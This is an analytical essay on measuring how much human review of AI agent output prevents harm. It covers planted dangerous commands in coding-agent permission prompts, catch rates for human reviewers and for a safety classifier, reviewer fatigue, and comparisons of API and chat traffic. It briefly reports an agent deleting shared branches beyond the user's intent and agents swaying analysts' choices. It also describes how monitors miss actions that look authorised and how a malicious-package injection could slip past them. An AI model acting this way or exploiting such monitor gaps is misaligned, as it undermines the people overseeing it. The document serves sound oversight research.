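Suppose all of these problems were solved and the true rates turned out to be 63 harmful sessions per 100,000 with manual approval and 24 with auto mode. We would still not know how many harmful sessions the human readers prevent, because auto mode replaces the person with a classifier rather than removing all checks. The difference of 39 between the two modes would be the same whatever the rate with no checks. If that rate were 70 per 100,000, the readers would prevent 7 harmful sessions and the classifier 46.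 If it were 700, the readers would prevent 637 and the classifier 676.

Claude Code also has a setting that is closer to the missing condition. In bypass permissions mode the agent acts without asking, and Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in it. Harm rates from a random sample of those sessions would give a first estimate of how often harm occurs when nobody checks, although people may choose this mode because they are working on something they wouldn't mind losing. Some sessions in the manual group also run many commands that nobody reads. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and 43% had rules for whole programming languages, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing any command. An analyst should therefore classify each action by whether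 a prompt appeared.

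## Planting dangerous output to measure how often readers catch it

A researcher who works from session logs has to decide afterwards which outputs were dangerous, and will overlook some of them. She can avoid this problem by planting outputs she knows to be dangerous in readers' normal work, making sure they can't do any damage, and recording whether readers stop them. The share of planted outputs that readers stop is an estimate of the catch rate.

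Planting is also much faster than waiting for dangerous outputs to occur. Model A from the two-model example produces 2 dangerous outputs per 1,000, so a researcher would have to follow about 500,000 of its outputs to observe how readers respond to 1,000 dangerous ones. Planting one per session would take 1,000 sessions. Even 100 planted outputs would give a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points when the catch rate is near 50%.

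Because the researcher decides how many dangerous outputs to plant, she needs a separate estimate of how often the model produces them on its own to calculate protection. The design also does not measure how much readers prevent dangerous output by steering the model, because the planted output appears whatever they have told it.

### Choosing and inserting the errors

The catch rate depends heavily on what the researcher plants. The best outputs to plant are dangerous ones that the same model has actually produced. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post from March 2026, describes several cases adapted from the company's internal incident log. In one, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant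 only the copies on his own machine. The command looks sensible but goes one step too far. A researcher who invents dangerous commands will probably write cruder ones, such as a command that wipes the disk.

A researcher can make the planted output harmless in several ways. With permission prompts, she can change only the text on the screen, so that approving the displayed command does nothing dangerous. With medical messages, she can invent the patients. In a working clinic, software could hold back a planted draft after a nurse approves it and ask the nurse for a new reply.

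The researcher should randomize which reader gets which planted output and when in the session it appears. The researcher should also plant harmless outputs that look as unusual as the dangerous ones. If readers block 30% of the dangerous commands and also 30% of the harmless but unfamiliar ones, they are reacting to unfamiliarity and will probably miss dangerous commands that look routine.

Finally, the researcher has to define what counts as a catch before the study starts, because a reader may rewrite half of the output and still leave the dangerous part in. A reader may also disbelieve the output without saying so. To count those cases, the researcher has to ask readers afterwards what they would have done.

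### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Anthropic published the results of such an experiment in its August 2026 announcement about auto mode. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also ran the auto mode classifier on the same commands.

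The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Both blocked 137 commands and allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
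| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

How much protection the testers add depends on what other checks exist. With no other check, they stop 143 commands. If the classifier is already in place and either it or the testers can block a command, the testers add only the 6 that the classifier would have let through, or 0.6% of all commands. The 143 is therefore the relevant figure for someone choosing between manual approval and no checks, and the 6 is relevant for someone who already uses auto mode and is deciding whether to approve every action as well.

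If the testers and the classifier made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 16. They caught only 6 (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large, so people and the classifier probably tend to miss the same commands. Multiplying the miss rates of the two layers therefore underestimates how many commands got past both here. It gives 100, but the actual number was 110.

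The calculation assumes that a block by either layer is final. But Anthropic explains that Claude sometimes responds to a block by asking the user for approval. If every blocked command went to a person who judged it as the testers did, the two layers together would stop only the 137 commands that both blocked, fewer than the testers stopped on their own. That figure is surely too low, because someone who gets an occasional request about a blocked action will probably read it more carefully than someone who gets dozens of routine requests. A researcher could measure the difference by planting the same commands with and without a notice that the classifier had blocked them.

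Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, so the catch rates could partly reflect indiscriminate blocking. This is unlikely for the classifier, which in the March evaluation blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. There is no comparable figure for the testers, so some of the 143 may have been people who refuse many prompts for other reasons. If the testers rejected harmless prompts as rarely as Claude Code users reject prompts in general (3%), most of their 13.6% catch rate would come from recognizing the danger.

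The number of different commands matters too. The margin of error on the human catch rate is about 2 points either way, but that covers only variation among testers. If the experiment showed each of nine commands to 117 testers, a classifier that always missed one of the commands would let 117 through and score 89%. Its score might be much higher or lower on nine other commands. Anthropic hasn't published the commands or how many there were.

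In the March evaluation, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had really attempted. In most of the real misses that the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user had said or approved earlier for permission. A planted command unrelated to the user's request comes with no such apparent permission, so the classifier may catch it more easily than a real dangerous command.

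### How vigilance changes during a session

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed about the same throughout the session.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates the likely cause with a thought experiment about two guards for the same coding agent. One asks for approval five times, and the reviewer considers each request. The other asks for far more approvals but lets a malicious action through, because by the three-hundredth harmless request the reviewer is approving out of habit. The paper concludes that designers have to budget the reviewer's attention as well as decide which actions are risky.

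If this is right, the catch rate for permission prompts depends on how many prompts a session contains. Suppose readers catch 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, and a dangerous command is equally likely at every prompt. The average catch rate is then 17% for a session of 50 prompts but 8% for a session of 200. A developer could raise the catch rate by showing fewer prompts, provided that the ones removed are harmless.

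Fatigue may not explain the whole fall from 17% to 5%, however. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who approve without reading get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented among those who reached the fiftieth. Anthropic hasn't published how it timed the swap. A stricter analysis would include only testers who got through at least, say, 80 prompts, and compare those who happened to get the planted command at prompt 10 with those who got it at prompt 60.

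A smaller experiment suggests alertness can fade much faster. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

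Repeated planting can also train the readers. Dissanayake and colleagues divided their study into two rounds and, after the first, showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. A company might plant errors to keep its reviewers alert, but the catch rate it measured would then apply only while it kept planting them. Anthropic avoided this problem by planting one command per tester.

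### Why approval rates don't measure protection

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but says that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex. The planted commands support that conclusion, but the approval rate itself is little evidence for it, because when danger is rare even a perfect reader approves almost everything. The table compares four readers who each see 1,000 prompts, one of which is dangerous.

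| Reader | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands blocked | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks only what is dangerous | 1 | 0 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Also refuses 29 safe commands she dislikes | 1 | 29 | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses 30 commands she dislikes, misses the danger | 0 | 30 | 97% | 0% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

If *f* is the share of safe outputs that readers block, the approval rate is

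1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*.

When the base rate *b* is 1 in 1,000, raising the catch rate *c* from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points. At that base rate, nearly all rejections are of safe commands. Changes in the approval rate over time are just as hard to interpret. The rate rose from 93% in the March post to 97% in August, which may mean that users had become more careless or that the model was proposing fewer commands they disliked.

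Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a task, which Anthropic cites as a sign that people scrutinise plans more than single commands. They probably do, but they may also reject a safe plan because they want a smaller change or a different approach. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% said they intervene because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

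Plan review may still prevent harm. A user who rejects a plan to rebuild the production database stops every dangerous command that would have followed. The 13.6% doesn't include this protection, because those commands never reach a permission prompt. To measure it, a researcher would have to plant dangerous steps in plans and compare how often users object to them with how often they object to equally unusual safe steps.

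Asking people how they review gives more direct evidence than counting their approvals. In the survey, 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for any single type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Even among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review.

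Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues found that the association remained after they adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, but they don't claim that knowing of a problem makes people careless.

People may also overrate their own care. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants in the Python study failed to fix a hidden defect in 43 cases, and in 34 of those they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A survey asking them whether they had caught the errors would have produced a catch rate that was much too high.

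### Errors that a reader has to think about

Errors in a medical message are usually harder to recognise than a dangerous command, which a tester can spot by reading one line. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted serious errors in four of 18 AI-generated replies to patients for a simulation reported in *npj Digital Medicine*. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed the replies, and all but one sent at least one bad reply. One of the four misspelt the name of a drug, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

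At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's summary of the paper. On average, they missed two thirds of the errors, a catch rate of about one third. This rate is based on only four errors, so another four could give a very different figure. Medical Economics reports that only five physicians flagged the reply about the child. That error was among the gravest of the four, so a catch rate weighted by severity might well be lower.

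Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each bad reply unchanged. At least 55% edited it, but at most 35% of all the physicians removed the error. So at least 20% edited the reply and left the error in. If the researchers had counted every edit as a catch, they would have reported a catch rate of at least 55%.

Physicians might catch more or fewer errors in real clinics than in this experiment. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were sound. If so, they should catch an even smaller share of errors in a clinic, where presumably far fewer than 4 in 18 drafts would be bad. But no patient was waiting for these replies, and physicians might read more carefully when one is. They might also ignore the draft and write their own reply, which stops the draft's error even if they never noticed it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging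 through patient portals* reports that in live trials, clinicians seldom used AI drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending.

The participants in the Python study did slightly better than the physicians, fixing 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). The defects were ordinary bugs, such as a failure on an unusual input, rather than dangerous output. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the result of a planted-error study depends heavily on which errors are planted. It also depends on the readers. Dissanayake and colleagues found that self-described beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

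Anthropic's testers missed a clearly dangerous command more often than these programmers missed a hidden defect. One likely reason is that the programmers' job was to hand in correct code, whereas a permission prompt interrupts someone who is trying to get something else done. Even an obvious danger is easy to miss if that person doesn't read the prompt. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

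The same design can measure influence when neither option is wrong. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment in which agents argued for one of two reasonable methods, chosen at random. The 50 analysts adopted the method the agents argued for in 86% of decisions, compared with about 50% expected without any influence.

### Whether 13.6% applies to ordinary work

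The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. A developer with a week of work in a folder and no backup would probably look harder at a command that deletes the folder, and would be more likely to recognise its name. The experiment therefore probably underestimates how often people stop commands that threaten their own work.

The danger in the experiment was blatant, though, which made it easier to catch. Many of the commands behind the real mishaps that Anthropic describes look like reasonable problem-solving, and a developer may read one in full and still approve it. If the experiment had used commands like these, the testers would probably have caught even fewer.

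It's less clear how knowing they were being evaluated affected the testers. People usually take more care when watched, but these testers didn't know that their answers to the prompts mattered. If they thought the vendor was judging their speed or their code, they may have hurried through the prompts. Some may also have recognised that the command was dangerous and approved it because nothing in a test environment seemed worth protecting. The vendor could have checked this by asking every tester at the end whether they had noticed anything dangerous.

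We also don't know how closely the testers resemble Claude Code's users. The announcement calls them professional testers in its text but developers in a chart caption. The human catch rate is too low if many of them had less programming experience than a typical user, and too high if many had more.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the experiment to justify a change to the product, so it stood to benefit if people caught few of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught many. Nothing suggests that it chose the commands unfairly, and in its March post it acknowledged the classifier's limits, calling it "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. If the company's interest did affect the design, the bias most likely favours the classifier. If Anthropic published the commands, an outside group could repeat the experiment and largely settle the question.

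These biases probably don't account for the whole gap between people and the classifier on blatant commands, because the human catch rate would have to be more than six times higher to match the classifier's. But they do make 13.6% a poor estimate of the catch rate in ordinary use. In another planted test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 7% of them after improvements, and Anthropic similarly cautions against treating that figure as the classifier's miss rate on real traffic.

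The day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison agreed on his weblog that people who have to click OK every few steps won't keep an agent safe, but pointed out that auto mode would also have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of another result in the announcement, that none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models in auto mode through malicious text had succeeded. Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly.

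Willison describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. A third-party software package comes with instructions to fetch some model files before running its tests, but the tool that fetches them is malicious and steals the user's data. A person who read the whole permission prompt would probably approve it too, because the command looks ordinary and the harmful code is in a package that the prompt doesn't show. To measure how often people stop such an attack, a researcher would have to plant this kind of command and let the testers look up the package as they normally could.

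## Comparing automated API traffic with chat use

A person who asks a chatbot a question sees the answer, but software can act on a model's output before anyone reads it. An online shop's program might send each complaint to a model and pay whatever refund the model suggests. Requests like these, sent by software rather than typed into a chat window, make up a model's API traffic. If the same model causes more harm through the API than in chat, the lack of human readers might be the reason. Model providers already hold millions of records from both channels, so this comparison doesn't require sending patients unread drafts or planting dangerous commands.

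Comparing automated API traffic with chat use would measure the protection that human reading provides if people read all chat output and no API output, and if the two channels were otherwise the same. In practice, people read a good deal of API output, may not check much of what they see in chat, and use the two channels for different work.

### What the comparison needs and what a provider can observe

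For each channel, an analyst needs the rate of harm, the share of outputs that a person reads before they take effect, and enough detail about the work to compare similar tasks, but a provider sees only part of this information.

| What the analyst needs to know | Chat | API traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person read the output? | The app displayed it, and a reply suggests that the user read some of it | The instructions and conversation history may contain hints |
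| Did the output take effect? | This usually happens outside the log | The log shows the action the model requested, but may not show whether it really happened |
| Which outputs belong together? | Those in one conversation | The provider may be unable to link separate requests |
| What else checks the output? | The provider's own safeguards, plus anything the user does | Safeguards in the customer's software, which the provider sees only in part |

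Being unable to link related API requests can badly distort the comparison. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines single tool calls because the company has no reliable way to group API requests into sessions. A tool call is a model's request to use a tool, for instance to run code or send a message. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 chat conversations and 10 of every 1,000 agent sessions cause harm, and each agent session consists of 40 tool calls. The agents then cause 0.25 harms per 1,000 tool calls, so chat looks 40 times as dangerous.

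Providers know more about their own products. For Claude Code, Anthropic has a model classify each session from its transcript and compares the result with automatically recorded data. That data showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code. But no comparable record shows whether the user read those changes.

### How much API output people read

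For its February 2026 study, Anthropic drew 998,481 tool calls at random from its public API and had Claude judge each one from its context. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls. 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If these estimates are roughly right, an analyst can't assume that API output goes unread.

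The 73% may overstate how often a human reads the output. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes found a human where there was none. For example, a program that asks the model to moderate a user's message includes text from a human who isn't supervising the model. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. A person can also direct an agent without reading each action before it runs.

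The estimate can also be too low, because people may read API output at a later step. If a program collects the model's draft letters and a clerk approves them each afternoon, the API log records the drafts but not the clerk's review. The true share of output that people read could therefore be lower or higher than 73%.

We also can't tell from an average over all calls how often people read the dangerous ones. In the sample, 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. These matter most for protection because nobody can undo them, but Anthropic doesn't give a separate rate of human involvement for them.

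It reports some form of human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more independence.

Difficulty therefore confounds any comparison of read and unread calls within the API. The stakes did the same in the earlier example of the firm, but here the confounding makes reading look more protective than it is. Suppose that 2 of every 1,000 simple calls and 20 of every 1,000 complex ones are dangerous, and that readers never catch anything. At Anthropic's rates of involvement, read calls would cause 9.8 harms per 1,000 and unread calls 14.9, so reading would appear to prevent about 5 harms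 per 1,000 calls.

### How often chat users check what they are told

We know less about whether people read model output in chat than the word "chat" suggests. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) sorts conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, into five categories by how the user works with the model. None of them records whether the user verified an answer. The "validation" category covers users who ask Claude for feedback on their own work, not users who check Claude's answers.

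In "directive" conversations, the user hands over a whole task with little back-and-forth. These made up 32% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025, according to Anthropic (2026). The log of such a conversation may end with the model's answer, and it looks the same whether the user then checked every figure or pasted the text into a report unread.

Longer conversations provide better evidence that someone read the output. In its most recent Economic Index report, which uses data from spring 2026, Anthropic found that the median conversation producing a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. Someone who asks for that many changes has presumably read at least parts of the drafts. But they may have been focused on tone and left an invented statistic in place.

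People also produce more output than they can read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents write. The estimate covers agents rather than simple chats, at a company that uses AI unusually heavily, but it shows that a person using the product won't necessarily read its output.

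A provider could measure checking in chat directly by asking a random sample of users, a day later, whether they had looked up a particular claim and what they had done with it. Users would probably overstate how much they check, judging by the programmers who were confident in their defective code. Counting how often users open the sources an answer cites would avoid this problem but miss people who check elsewhere.

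### Correcting for the small difference in reading

Model B from the two-model example causes 10 harms per 1,000 outputs when nobody reads them and 1 when somebody does, so reading prevents 9. Assume that people read all of its chat output and 73% of its API output, and that the channels are otherwise identical. Chat then causes 1 harm per 1,000 outputs. The API causes

0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 10 = 3.43.

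The difference is 2.43 harms per 1,000, which is only 27% of the true protection because most API output had readers too. An analyst who treated the raw difference as the protection from readers would underestimate it by 73%.

The correction is to divide by the difference in exposure, meaning the difference between the shares of output that people read:

protection = (API harm rate − chat harm rate) / (share read in chat − share read through the API).

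Here that gives 2.43 / 0.27 = 9, the right answer. This is an instrumental-variable estimate. The instrument is the channel, which changes how often people read the output and supposedly affects harm in no other way. Even if that is true, the estimate applies only to outputs that somebody would read in chat but not through the API. According to Anthropic's figures, these outputs come disproportionately from complex tasks.

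The result is very sensitive to the shares of output that people read. If people really read only 50% of the API output, it causes 5.5 harms per 1,000, and dividing the difference of 4.5 by 0.27 gives a protection of 16.7. This is impossible because model B causes only 10 harms per 1,000 with no readers. If hidden downstream review raises the true share to 90%, the same calculation gives 3.3. If chat users read only 80% of what they receive, the difference in reading between the channels shrinks to 7 percentage points, so the raw difference in harm contains only 7% of the protection.

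Dilution also increases the number of outputs the study needs. By the formula given earlier, detecting the difference for model B takes about 5,900 outputs per channel, compared with 1,060 in an experiment where one group has readers and the other has none. For the safer model A, the number rises from 23,500 to about 244,000. Providers have enough traffic for this, but they would have to grade all those outputs for harm.

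### Why the channel affects harm in other ways

Dividing by 0.27 multiplies every other difference between the channels by 3.7, so even small ones matter. The Economic Index documents several large ones.

Appel and colleagues compared conversations on Claude.ai with a million API records from August 2025. They classified 77% of the API records as automation and 12% as augmentation, while Claude.ai conversations split about evenly between the two. "Automation" covers directive use and "feedback loops", in which the user hands over a task and comments on the result when necessary. "Augmentation" covers learning, working on a task with Claude and asking for feedback.

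The 77% can include output that people read. A man who asks for a translation and studies every line of it counts as automation. Appel and colleagues describe API output as flowing to end users or to other software, and an end user of a company's support chatbot reads what the model writes. So 77% automation in August 2025 is compatible with human involvement in 73% of tool calls a few months later. The unit of measurement may also have widened the gap between the API and chat figures. Each API record is a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, and such a pair probably looks more like simple delegation than a whole conversation does.

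The series is hard to extend with later reports. In November 2025, Anthropic classified 45% of Claude.ai conversations as automated and 52% as augmented, and API use was still mostly automated. In the February 2026 data, Anthropic found that automation had "decreased sharply" in API traffic. By then Claude Code, which splits a programming job into many small requests, had become a large part of the API sample, so the API figures include work by developers who are at a keyboard and may be watching. In its most recent report, Anthropic compares products by how much they leave to the model's judgement, and it merges chat with Cowork, an agent that manages files and works across applications, so the chat figures now include agent work.

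The mix of tasks also differs between the channels. In August 2025, computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of Claude.ai use and 44% of API use, while education made up 12% of Claude.ai use and 4% of API use. If computer and mathematical tasks cause 10 harms per 1,000 outputs in both channels and all other tasks cause 1, the API has 0.72 more harms per 1,000 outputs because of the task mix alone. Dividing this by 0.27 gives an apparent protection of 2.7 harms per 1,000 outputs, even if readers prevent none.

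The two channels also differ in their users and models. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude.ai use as consumer use and API use as mostly business use. A business may employ engineers who test a prompt for weeks before releasing it, and it writes its own system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request). In the spring 2026 data, Anthropic's most capable class of models, Opus, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Unless the analyst compares the same model in both channels, some of the difference in harm will come from the models.

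Other safeguards can replace a human reader. In the February study, 80% of tool calls had some apparent safeguard and 73% had a human in the loop, so at least 7% of all calls, and at least a quarter of those without a human, had another safeguard. Comparing these calls with chat measures the protection readers provide relative to other safeguards, as Anthropic's comparison of manual approval and auto mode did.

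Finally, the provider learns of different harms in each channel. If a chat user takes the wrong dose at home, the log contains only the advice, whereas an agent's order for a financial trade appears in the log itself. Even then, Anthropic couldn't tell whether anyone executed the trade, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were safety tests. For their geographical analysis, Appel and colleagues used Claude.ai conversations that excluded any Anthropic had flagged as potential violations of its safety rules. This makes sense for a study of the economy, but a study of harm would have to include them.

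The table shows how far off the corrected estimate can be. In every row, people read all chat output and 73% of API output, and reading prevents 9 harms per 1,000 chat outputs.

| How the channels differ apart from reading | Chat harms per 1,000 | API harms per 1,000 | Estimated protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 3.43 | 9.0 |
| API tasks are twice as dangerous | 1 | 6.86 | 21.7 |
| Software blocks half of the dangerous outputs that nobody reads | 1 | 2.08 | 4.0 |
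| Half of the harm from chat never reaches the record | 0.5 | 3.43 | 10.9 |
| Half of the harm from the API never reaches the record | 1 | 1.715 | 2.6 |

Several of these differences probably exist at once, and nobody knows their sizes. They might cancel out, but the data wouldn't show it.

### When the model behaves differently with tools

Even for the same user and task, a model may produce more dangerous output when it has tools than when it can only write text. This confounder is the hardest to remove, because it remains even when an analyst matches the tasks perfectly.

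There are several reasons to expect a difference. A model that has learned to refuse harmful questions in conversation may fail to recognise the same request when it is split into ordinary-looking steps. An agent also makes more decisions per task. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* warns that agents have more room to misread what users want and are targets for prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to trick a model into harmful actions. An agent that opens web pages and files will encounter such attacks more often than a chatbot that receives only what its user types.

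The difference could also go the other way. In Claude Code, the model asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which may prevent some mistakes if somebody answers. If an unattended agent has to guess instead of asking, the resulting harm belongs in the estimate of protection, because a person would have prevented it by replying. Harm from the tools themselves doesn't belong in the estimate, but raw traffic mixes the two kinds of harm because agents with tools are more often unattended.

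To measure how much the tools matter, a researcher has to send the same requests through both channels under the same conditions. The effect can't be estimated from usage statistics because users don't do this. She could write several hundred harmful requests and give each one to the same model version in two forms. In the chat form, the model can only write text, such as a threatening message to a former employee. In the tool form, it also has an imitation messaging tool and is told to send the message. She keeps the system prompt and all other wording as similar as possible and repeats each request several times.

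Scoring needs care because writing a threat and sending one are different acts. A useful intermediate version of the test gives the model the messaging tool but asks only for the text. If the model refuses less often in this version than in plain chat, the presence of tools has changed its behaviour. If the refusal rate changes only when the model is asked to send the message, the request to act caused the change. The researcher should also record whether the model completes the task, since an agent that agrees to do something harmful may not be able to finish it.

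Each request appears in both forms, so only requests with different results contribute to the estimate. Suppose that, out of 500 requests, the model refuses 40 in chat but carries them out with tools, and carries out 15 in chat but refuses them with tools. The tool version then produces harmful output 5 percentage points more often, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 8 points.

A gap of that size would invalidate the channel comparison. Suppose the model complies with 50 of every 1,000 harmful requests in chat and 100 of every 1,000 with tools. The people sending these requests want the harm, so their reading prevents none of it. Yet dividing the difference of 50 by 0.27 gives an apparent protection of 185 harms per 1,000 requests, which is more than the agent causes in total. Accidental harm needs a separate version of the test, using innocent requests that leave room for a dangerous mistake,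 because a model can be good at refusing harmful requests and still be careless with files.

The Economic Index compares the same kind of work across products, though it measures delegation rather than danger. Anthropic rated how much each conversation left to the model's judgement on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations, and about two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks. The median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt, compared with 13 rounds in chat and Cowork. Among conversations served by Sonnet, another class of Claude models, the gap was still 0.26 points. Matching on the model and the type of output therefore doesn't remove differences in how the model is used in each product.

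### Matching, replaying and following one customer

The easiest correction is to match records by task. Anthropic already assigns records from both channels to tasks in O*NET, a United States database of occupations. In November 2025, the most common task in both channels was modifying software to correct errors, which accounted for 6% of Claude.ai conversations and one in ten API records. An analyst could compare harm within each task that is common in both channels, then average the differences using the same task weights for both. This would remove the 0.72 harms per 1,000 that came from the larger share of programming in API traffic.

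Even a narrow task can cover very different work. Correcting errors in software includes both a student's homework and a bank's payment system, and the bank is more likely to use the API. Also matching on the model, the tools and the possible damage would help. Such adjustments can change an estimate. In the February 2026 Index report, users who had joined at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Comparing people within the same narrow tasks reduced the gap to about 3 points, and adding the model, country and type of use raised it to about 4. Anthropic could record all of those factors, but it can't match on downstream review that it doesn't see.

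Matching would also work better if analysts recorded what the person does instead of which channel the request came through. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A developer who approves every command is an approver even if her requests arrive through the API, and a chat user who lets an agent work on his files overnight is at most an observer. Customers could declare the user's role with each request, which would be more reliable than a model's guess from context.

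Replaying prompts shows whether the model behaves differently in the two settings. The researcher takes a sample of real chat prompts, with the users' consent, and runs them again in the API setting, with its system prompt and tools, in an isolated environment. She does the same with API prompts in the chat setting. Graders who don't know the setting then judge how much harm each output would do if it took effect as written. Since the prompts are identical, any consistent difference comes from the setting. A conversation is harder to replay than a single request because the user's later messages respond to the model's earlier answers. The researcher can keep the recorded conversation up to a certain point and regenerate only the next answer, but the recorded part still contains any warnings the user had already given, as with a replayed permission prompt.

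The replays may let the researcher estimate the protection from reading without comparing chat with API traffic. If model B's chat prompts lead to 10 dangerous outputs per 1,000 when she reruns them in the chat setting, and chat users suffer 1 harm per 1,000, then reading prevents about 9 harms per 1,000. As in the shadow variant of the randomised trial, though, she mustn't compare judged harm with recorded harm.

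Following one customer as it automates removes the effect of stable differences between customers. A company may begin by having employees paste insurance claims into a chat window, then send the claims through the API with an employee approving each result, and finally let the software act alone. The type of claim, the company's records and how it notices mistakes may stay much the same. Wilmers and colleagues used this approach to study productivity and found that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. A study of protection would instead track harm per claim.

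Companies probably automate the tasks that have gone well and keep people on the rest, so the tasks change even when the customer stays the same. The February 2026 Index report found that coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API. If the easiest programming tasks move first, the average danger of a programming task can rise in both channels without any task becoming more dangerous. The researcher should therefore follow the same type of claim through all three stages.

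She also needs the date people stopped reading, which the API log doesn't contain, so she would have to ask. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude about how they were adapting to it. Similar interviews could establish when each company dropped its review, what replaced it and which cases still go to a person. The middle stage of automation is the most useful, because requests already arrive through the API but employees still approve them. If the company is going to drop the approvals anyway, it could first drop them for a random half of its low-risk claims, which would make this a randomised trial within a single channel.

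## Testing with simulated readers

A company that can't risk paying even low-value claims unread can test doing so in a simulation. A language model plays the employee who approves the claims, and the payments go to an imitation bank account. Researchers call a model that plays a person a simulated user. In a study of protection it is also a simulated reader, because it reads what the tested model writes and decides what happens to it. API traffic and chat differ in their tasks, tools and users, but a simulation can keep these the same and change only whether anyone reads the output.

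### Running each task with and without the reader

The researcher needs a set of tasks and an isolated copy of the systems the model would act on. For each task, she writes a brief for the simulated reader describing what the person being simulated wants, knows and can look up. In an insurance task, the simulated employee might know that the policy excludes phones more than two years old, but have to open the receipt to see how old the phone is.

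In the read condition, every output of the tested model goes to the simulated reader, which can accept, question, correct, reject or ignore it. In the unread condition, the same model gets the same opening request, and everything it writes takes effect at once. Afterwards a script searches the copied systems for specified harms, such as a payment to the wrong customer. The evaluator repeats each task perhaps 20 times in each condition, as with the replayed permission prompts. The estimated protection is the share of unread runs that end in harm minus the share of read runs that do.

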